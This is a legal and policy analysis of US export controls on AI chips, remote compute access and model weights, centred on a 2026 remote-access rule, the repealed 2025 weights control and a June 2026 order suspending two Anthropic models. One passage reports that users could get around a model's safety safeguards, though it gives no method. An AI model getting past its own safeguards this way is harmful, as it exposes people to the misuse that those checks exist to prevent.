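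This is the hardest of the rule's exclusions to rely on because it depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the customer can change that in an afternoon. A retailer that has 1,000 chips for product recommendations could use them to train a chatbot over the weekend. The cloud provider often cannot tell the difference, and many customers would refuse to let it inspect their work. Some products also combine the two uses, such as a shopping assistant that recommends goods in conversation. A provider can reduce the risk by limiting the chips to recommendations in the contract and checking for usage that looks like large training runs. But if it learned that the customer had changed the chips' use, it would still need a license to keep supplying them.

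The rule's other main part, which requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, has a different exclusion. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, sends or transfers the chips must report these transactions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

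This exclusion is much easier to use because a supplier can check where its customer's parent company is based, and the answer rarely changes. The main danger is that a supplier that forgets to file a report may lose the exclusion for that shipment. The list of countries is less stable than the exclusion because the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

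The exclusion does not appear to cover the customers of a US company's data center. The American company in Johor can receive its chips without a license under the five-country requirement, but it still has to count the computing power it supplies to the start-up and the bank. If it knew about those customers when it ordered the chips, the supplier may need a license for the original shipment too.

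### Checking customers and existing contracts

BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries owns or controls part of them, directly or through other companies. This goes further than both the license requirement and BIS's general guidance, under which a company has no duty to investigate if nothing looks suspicious. For example, a Canadian company with a small Chinese shareholder does not have a Chinese headquarters or parent, but BIS still expects the provider to look into the shareholding.

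BIS had already used this approach in individual licenses. Under a January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register, applicants had to show that the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users that were located, or had an ultimate parent based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An operator that kept such lists will find it easier to comply with the November rule.

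Data centers that already supplied these companies must have the license by the 90-day deadline, February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A pending application may not be enough. BIS can enforce the deadline against a foreign operator by refusing it more American chips, even if BIS has no realistic way to collect a fine.

The legal position of these older contracts is uncertain. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they already needed licenses for advanced chips intended for companies based in China and the other listed countries, wherever the chips were going. BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centers continue using and servicing their chips until further notice, but did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026). Because BIS could also end this permission at any time, it is a weak basis for a ten-year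 investment.

According to Wiley, US export controls before November did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves would need a license. In the new rule, BIS makes several assertions about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese-headquartered companies that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The 2009 opinion supports an operator that only rented out computing power. The operator's position is weaker if it bought the chips specifically for a Chinese customer, because BIS can then argue that the exporter needed a license for the original shipment.

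A reliable explanation of the rule may also be harder to get than usual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was a first in the fellow's experience. A company that asks BIS for an advisory opinion will therefore be asking an agency that did not write the text. There is also likely to be pressure to read the rule strictly. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

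### Hosted models under the chip rule

The rule regulates chips, but it can affect companies that sell access to models. BIS says the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a listed company, and names both training and running advanced AI models as concerns. Suppose an American developer runs its model in the Johor data center and sells access to the Shenzhen bank. The bank receives answers rather than machine time, but the chips produce those answers for it, so BIS could reasonably call this indirect access to computing power.

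Few customers would reach the threshold this way. The bank would have to send enough requests to occupy about 760 H100s, far more than a typical office needs. The developer should give more attention to companies that resell its model to thousands of users, and to Chinese technology groups that build it into their own products. It will also have to decide how to measure their use, because the threshold measures the chips' capacity and a hosted model usually serves many customers on the same chips. Reserving a fixed group of chips for a large Chinese customer would make the calculation simple. If the customer shares chips with others, the developer could use the customer's busiest hour as a cautious estimate.

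Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not completely overturn it. For hosted models, the location of the servers now matters more. A developer that serves the bank from Virginia can still rely on the 2014 opinion and appears to be outside the new chip control. If it serves the bank from Johor, it has exported its weights to Malaysia and is using chips that the new control covers.

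BIS could also write a similar control for model weights, requiring a license to send them to a foreign data center that serves certain customers and applying the requirement again if the customers changed. It would not need new powers from Congress, because the weights would already have left the country. Controlling remote use of weights that stay in the United States would be much harder to justify under ECRA's present definition of an export.

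## The 2025 rule on model weights and its exemption for open models

BIS has written only one export control for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It created the entry in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a longer rule on advanced chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry had little practical effect, but it is the only detailed US attempt to say which models need a license. Whether a model needed one depended partly on how good the best open-weight models were. Figures published in December 2026 show how the control would have worked with more recent models.

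### What the entry controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) why it wanted to control weights as well as chips. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing the weights takes a great deal of computing power. BIS feared that advanced models could strengthen cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

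The entry covered closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer would need about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed to carry out 10^26 operations in a year. BIS required a license to send the weights of such a model to any country, including close allies.

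The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad. According to AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if they were produced in a data center built with controlled advanced chips. A French company that trained a closed model in Lyon on such chips would have needed a BIS license to sell a copy to a Brazilian customer.

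The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. Perkins Coie describes another exemption for closed models that a company makes by further training an open model. The entry controlled such a model only if the further training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

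If a company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps its improved version private, it could add about 6.7 × 10^25 operations before the entry applied, assuming the total includes the extra training. For any model above the main threshold, the percentage determines whether the entry applies, because a quarter of 10^26 is exactly 2.5 × 10^25.

### Allied companies, employees and hosted access

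A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies could receive controlled weights under a new license exception called AIA. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and 11 other European countries. BIS would normally refuse a license for a company headquartered outside the United States and these allies, and a German subsidiary of a Brazilian company counted as Brazilian for this purpose. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list of allies.

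The exception also covered offices and data centers that these companies ran elsewhere, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An American developer could have sent its weights to its own data center in Malaysia, for example, but only if the center met strict security rules. Among other things, the operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. BIS allowed such transfers because it recognized that American developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service.

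BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed countries. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could have opened the weights without a license. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not allow this. The doctoral student in the earlier example, who joined a university group studying a company's unreleased model, probably would not have qualified for the exemption.

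The rule left hosted access to models largely unrestricted. BIS wrote that data centers approved in advance could offer access to models through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to a model), and that it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. This is good evidence that in 2025 BIS did not regard using a hosted model as an export of its weights. However, if a cloud company rented computers to a company from outside the listed countries to train a model above the threshold, BIS expected it to ask whether the customer meant to export the trained model.

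### BIS's reasons and its critics

The essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, which criticizes the exemptions, quotes BIS's reasons for them. BIS thought that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, because anyone with hostile purposes would have "no incentive to divert" one when they could download a better model for free.

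In the first explanation, BIS evidently assumed that a developer does not need a license to post weights for the first time. BIS also ended the data center conditions by stating that they do not prevent the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. It has since repealed the rule, but a developer could still cite both passages as evidence of how the agency understood publication.

The essay objects that the exemption for weaker closed models only expands, because BIS loses control of more closed models each time open ones improve. BIS could reply that this is the purpose of the exemption, since controlling a model achieves little if an adversary can download a better one.

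That reply depends on "better" meaning the same thing for every purpose. A closed model with ordinary average scores might be unusually good at finding software flaws, or much cheaper to run. The largest open models need a lot of hardware, so an adversary with few advanced chips could prefer a smaller closed model to a stronger open one. BIS's reasoning is sound for general-purpose models of similar size, but weaker for specialized or very efficient ones.

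The word "currently" gave supporters of open models a different reason to worry. The NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had advised the government to keep collecting evidence on open-weight models, including how far they were behind proprietary ones, and to compare it with set thresholds. If the risks became significant enough, the government could change its approach. A developer planning an open release two years ahead could not be sure the exemption would last.

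The case for a more permanent exemption is mostly about who gets to build with AI. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argues that American leadership depends on a strong, open ecosystem rather than on any single frontier model. It also says that open weights give companies more control over the technology they rely on. The letter is not about ECCN 4E091, but it makes a good argument for exempting most open models. It does not address the concern that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

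### From announcement to repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a replacement. The rule drew 67 public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), far fewer than the almost 300 on the 2015 intrusion software proposal, perhaps because many companies expected the new administration to drop the rule.

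ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule without adding a new control on weights, and confirmed that it had never enforced the 2025 rule.

During those 18 months, a company that sent controlled weights to a customer in Brazil without a license relied on BIS's promise not to enforce a rule that was still legally in effect. The risk was probably small, but the promise was not a safe harbor in the sense used here, because BIS could have withdrawn it more easily than it could have written a new control.

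### What the threshold would have missed in 2026

BIS chose a threshold based on training operations because developers were using several times more computing power each year to train their largest models. It expected them to build far larger clusters by the end of the decade. If capability kept rising mainly with scale, a fixed threshold would cover only the most advanced models. Anthropic also seemed to expect continued scaling. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), the company said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger.

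Many of them turned out to be smaller than expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than the rule's threshold of 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributed this to progress in algorithms and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the operation count includes reinforcement learning.

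ECCN 4E091 would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Kaplan did not say which ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the threshold, and that Opus 5.5 and the Mythos and Fable models could be above it. If that is right, the entry would have covered the weights of the two models in the June 2026 letter, but not customers' hosted access to them.

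The threshold also favors developers that train more efficiently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If so, a competitor could have needed a license for a model no better than one Anthropic could export freely. Developers usually keep their training figures secret, so BIS would have had trouble checking either company's figures.

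McCandlish warned that rules based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models. He said reliance on that number had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. China's October 2026 draft controls also use 10^26.

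A lower compute threshold would cover more of today's capable models, but BIS would have to keep reducing it as training became more efficient. One advantage of a compute threshold as a safe harbor is that developers can count their own operations and usually plan before training to stay below the limit, whereas they cannot predict a model's test scores as well.

Limits could also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan discusses this measure as a way to pace AI development, not as an export threshold. Because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, it could miss many of the same improvements if used on its own.

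### Operations or capability

The exemption for weaker closed models used both benchmark scores and training operations. A developer first had to find the most capable published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and then work out how many operations someone would need to train a model that capable. The developer's closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than that, whatever its own test scores.

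This can produce results that BIS's reasoning does not support. The table compares the exemption with a simpler one based only on capability, assuming that matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Closed model's training operations | Compared with the best open model | License under the 2025 rule? | License if only capability counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | More capable | No, below the main threshold | Yes |
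| 2 × 10^26 | More capable | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^26 | Less capable | Yes | No |
| 4 × 10^26 | More capable | Yes | Yes |

When BIS wrote the rule, it could reasonably expect operations and capability to rise together, which would make the cases in the second and third rows rare. Judging by Anthropic's figures, those cases could have been common in 2026.

The exemption might not have removed the license requirement for any model. Closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already outside the entry, so the exemption helped a developer only if matching the best open model took more than that. If Anthropic could advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, an efficient developer could probably match an open model with fewer too. A less efficient developer that had used 2 × 10^26 operations would then still have needed a license, even if its model was worse than one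 anybody could download.

It is also unclear whose methods determined how many operations were "needed". Perkins Coie refers to the minimum, which suggests the most efficient method available. But the most efficient developers rarely publish their methods, so competitors could only guess at the number. The number could also have fallen as methods improved, so a closed model exempt in March might have needed a license in June. A company could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt, but the rule did not say what would happen if the number later changed.

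### How soon open models would have caught up

BIS could have avoided much of this by applying its reasoning directly and exempting any closed model that an open model matched on benchmarks. Closed models would then have become exempt quickly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

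The best open model in December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 64 days earlier, so an exemption based on the Progress Index would have covered Fable 5.1 after about two months. Fable 5, one of the two models in the June letter, reached its level on June 9, and the exemption would have covered it within 148 days.

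By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind because no open model had overtaken it. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with 368 points to Kimi's 337. BIS could still have required a license for Claude Fable 5.2's weights if the model was above the compute threshold. At any given time, the control would have covered little more than closed models from the previous few months and any stronger unreleased models.

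A Chinese company would also have decided when some American models became exportable, because the exemption depended on the best model published anywhere and Moonshot chose when to publish Kimi. BIS could have delayed this only by changing the rule.

The choice of benchmarks would have mattered nearly as much as the release date. On another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. On that measure, publishing Kimi's weights would have freed nearly every leading closed model from control. By December 4, after more closed models had come out, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best of them (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

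Kimi did much worse on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they carry out real users' tasks. The Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it was first among open models but thirteenth overall. The 2025 rule did not name its benchmarks. It referred to an "aggregate" of them in one place and an "average" in another, so a developer and BIS could have chosen different tests in good faith and disagreed about whether a model needed a license.

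The same report shows how much a company can improve an open model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of further reinforcement learning and changing parts of its architecture. An American company could have tried something similar with K3's published weights and kept the result private. Under the 2025 rule, it could have exported the new weights without a license if the extra training was no more than a quarter of the total, however much better the model had become.

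Kimi's size also limits how useful a free download is to an adversary. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in their standard format and about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. A smaller closed model that matched Kimi's scores could be much easier to run, and this exemption would have lifted the controls on it the same day.

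## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all users worldwide. The order was the first US restriction on AI models since the 2025 rule, and the first time anyone had enforced export controls against an AI model. Commerce could justify most of it only by treating a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

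### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards and sold it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement extended to deemed exports, and so to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened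 criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger. Legion LegalTech, a customer that later sued, alleged that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Their location would not have settled it, because a French citizen in Boston is still a foreign person. Civil liability was strict, so the company could be liable for a wrong guess even if it had acted in good faith. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

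The cloud companies that resold Fable could not safely have kept it running either, even though Lutnick had written only to Anthropic. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Commerce's view that a company can be strictly liable for helping someone else violate the export rules. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations involving parcels it had carried for other people.

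Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23.

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a third letter, on June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

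### Two accounts of the risk

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's fullest early explanation, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought the flaw made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

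Anthropic agreed that the safeguards could be bypassed but considered the problem minor. It said the method worked only in narrow circumstances and exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that several older, weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter that stops the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

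Commerce has not published an evaluation that would settle the disagreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers seem to have been less worried than the letter suggested, at least by the end of June.

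### The power over emerging technology

Lutnick based the order partly on section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, the part of ECRA that deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". The provision seems to fit well, because *Title 50 § 4817* allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind.

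However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several agencies, including Defense, Energy and State, to first identify the technology through a process that includes a notice and comment period. They must also consider how far the technology has developed abroad and whether controls would limit its spread. There is no public evidence that they had done this for Fable or Mythos, which were three days old.

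The four House members asked about this. Kessler partly answered in July, confirming that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and arguing that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be right for letters under the EAR's end-use rules, but it does not resolve the objection under section 4817, which puts the interagency process before any control. Commerce could argue that it had already identified some broader category of AI technology and did not have to repeat the process for each model. It could not rely on ECRA's exemption from the general law on public comment, because ECRA itself requires the comment period in section 4817.

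Section 4817 also provides that the Secretary "shall not be required" to impose a license requirement on five kinds of transaction, listed in paragraph (b)(4)(C). One is the sale or license of a finished item that an American company generally makes available to its customers, which arguably covers a Fable subscription. This is weaker than a safe harbor because the Secretary may still choose to require a license. Under paragraph (b)(4)(A), the Secretary "may not control" certain technology at all.

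The list therefore relieves Commerce of a duty without limiting its power. Elsewhere, section 4817 tells Commerce to require licenses, at a minimum, for exports of identified technology to embargoed countries, except as paragraph (b)(4) provides. The list lets Commerce allow a routine sale to one of those countries without a license. But Commerce may still require a license for every such sale, and Anthropic could not have relied on the list to refuse.

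The prohibition in paragraph (b)(4)(A) might have been more useful to Anthropic. It protects technology described in section 1702(b), a provision of the emergency sanctions law that exempts "informational materials" such as publications and films. The Harvard Law Review says the export rules lack this limit. That is true of the EAR in general, but section 4817 applies the limit to any control imposed under that section. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable and its replies were informational materials. The argument is more convincing for the replies, which people read, than for the model, which no customer receives. It also would not defeat a control that rested only on Lutnick's other ground.

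### A rule about military intelligence

That other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which does not require Commerce to identify a technology first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country in Group E, such as Iran or Cuba.

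BIS defines the forbidden uses and users narrowly. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military intelligence service. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance branch of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. This definition excludes Chinese banks and civilian spy agencies, though BIS covers the latter in a different section.

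Lutnick used this rule to require a license for every foreign person, including a programmer in Canada, a hospital in Kenya and a German engineer on Anthropic's staff. The Harvard Law Review calls the choice of rule odd and notes that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but that such a broad requirement was unprecedented.

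Commerce's best defense is that section 744.22(b) concerns the risk of diversion and covers the listed countries' military intelligence services "wherever located". A GRU officer could open an account in Toronto under a false name, and Anthropic had just admitted that it could not reliably check who its users were. If nobody could tell the officer from other customers, Commerce could argue that only a worldwide requirement would remove the risk.

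This argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify the whole order. The same officer could have posed as an American, and Lutnick did not restrict Americans. Anthropic also knew who its own foreign employees were, so the difficulty of identifying customers was no reason to restrict those employees. If a company's inability to identify its customers justified requiring a license for every foreigner, the words "specific exports" would mean very little. Lutnick could have written a narrower letter, covering the listed countries and any customer that Anthropic had reason to connect with their military intelligence services.

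Anthropic could not realistically have applied for licenses instead. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and applicants must describe everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have had nothing to describe for the Canadian programmer. It would also have needed individual licenses for a product that, by its own account, had hundreds of millions of users.

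### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds give Commerce power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If using a hosted model is none of these, neither ground supports shutting down ordinary access.

Commerce evidently treated access to the models as something that needed a license, although the central sentence of the June 12 letter mentions only the export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", not prompts or access. In the June 26 letter, quoted by Reddie (2026), Lutnick found the safeguards good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 and removed the license requirement for those partners. A company willing to take the risk might have read the June 12 sentence as covering the weights alone. It could then have kept the weights on American servers, stopped foreign employees from opening them and gone on serving customers.

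Lutnick also treated the two products differently, although they share an underlying model. From June 26, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but not with Fable, which had more. This is hard to explain as a control on weights, so Commerce may have been trying to control which version each group of people could use. The EAR have no established category for that kind of control.

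The main objection to Commerce's position is that users of a hosted model learn nothing about how it works. Under the EAR, a release must reveal technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review points out that Fable's users never saw its weights, architecture or code, and that in 2016 BIS did not consider even a brief look at an item to be necessarily a release. Without a release there is no deemed export, so Commerce had no basis for cutting off foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, Commerce could argue instead that Anthropic was exporting the model. But only the model's replies leave the country, and BIS's cloud opinions support distinguishing them from the model itself.

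The Harvard Law Review also compares a hosted model with object code. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. If the chance of slow, difficult reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of technology, access to a chatbot arguably should not be treated more strictly. The comparison is weaker for customers in other countries, because sending object code abroad is an export. Commerce might also argue that BIS needed an express exclusion for object code and has never written one for model access.

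Commerce could instead argue that access to a model amounts to a release because it allows distillation. A rival can train its own model on enormous numbers of the original model's answers and acquire some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories do this to its models.

The risk of distillation is a serious reason to control large-scale use, but it only weakly supports calling every conversation an export. A lawyer in Madrid who asks Fable to shorten a contract learns almost nothing that would help anyone build a rival model. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and a possible future distillation campaign is even more remote. Successful distillation would also give a rival new weights, not a copy of Anthropic's. Neither side described distillation as the danger in June.

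Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein suggested a different approach, in which some of a model's replies could be technology under the EAR. If Fable gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the reply might be controlled technology. Anthropic would plainly have released it, because the user could read it on the screen. Commerce would not have to show that the user had learned anything about the model.

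This is Commerce's most promising theory, but it does not fit Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their replies would help someone develop or use. Mayer Brown raises the same problem. Most replies, such as a recipe or an explanation that repeats a published textbook, would not be controlled technology in any case. Rozenshtein recognized that Commerce could defend a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop the dangerous replies. The two sides disagreed about whether they did. A precaution also concerns replies that the model has not yet written, so BIS's position on potential access becomes relevant again.

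Commerce therefore had a reasonable argument for controlling the weights, including foreign employees' access to them, if it could show that either of Lutnick's grounds applied. It may also have power over particular replies from the models. Neither power justifies requiring a license for every foreigner who asks the models a question.

### The claim that Fable was published

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but the current test is whether the technology or software itself is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic never gave the public Fable's weights or code, so its customers had no copy to pass on.

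The argument that Fable was published because anyone could buy a subscription is weak. BIS does count a subscription that anyone can buy as a form of publication, but a magazine's subscribers receive the articles and can share them, whereas Fable's subscribers received answers to their own questions. If a user posted an answer on a public website, that would publish the answer but not the model. The argument is even weaker for Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to chosen partners.

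This argument would also have carried a considerable risk for Anthropic, and arguing that it had exported nothing was safer. To show that it had published Fable by letting people use it, the company would have had to claim that use makes the model itself available, which is much the same as what Commerce claimed when it treated access as a transfer. A court might then have accepted that claim, found that the terms of service restricted further sharing, and upheld the order.

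### Publication, research, testing and deployment under the letters

Lutnick's restriction covered the two models but not information about them. Anthropic's published safety findings on Fable and Mythos remained outside the EAR, and foreign researchers could still discuss them. The weights were unpublished when the letter arrived, so to post them Anthropic would have had to rely on the untested argument that a first public upload is not an export.

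Foreign academics lost access to the models regardless of what they were studying. The fundamental research exclusion did not help them because it covers the results of research, not a company's model used to conduct it. A Brazilian doctoral student who had saved Fable's answers before the shutdown could still analyze them and publish the results, but could not collect more. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted the "foreign national employees" of listed organizations, so a student who was not on the payroll might not have qualified, even at a listed university.

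Outside testers had no exemption either. The UK AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It was evaluating the models again when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It could still report flaws it had already found to Anthropic, but it could not check whether the new filter worked. American government testers were allowed to check it, and CAISI did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

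The order disrupted far more ordinary sales than it legally prohibited. Anthropic could lawfully have continued to serve Americans and permanent residents, but it could not identify them quickly enough. If it had reopened Fable for them alone, business customers would have had to screen their own users. An American law firm with one Canadian associate, for example, would have had to stop that associate from using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls based on AI users' nationality.

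Commerce ended the disruption by narrowing and then withdrawing its own requirement. None of the standing exemptions in the EAR did so.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that fell behind during a suspension could not catch up. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

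Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on it. Anthropic was not a party to the case. The models were available again a week later, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. No court decided whether using Fable was an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said that without clear rules every company building on American AI faced the same threat of "arbitrary disruption".

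Legion might well have lost if it had continued. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code rules out most challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the main alternative is to claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Millett explained in the FedEx case that the challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in interpreting the statute is not enough. The court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass in American football, which rarely succeeds.

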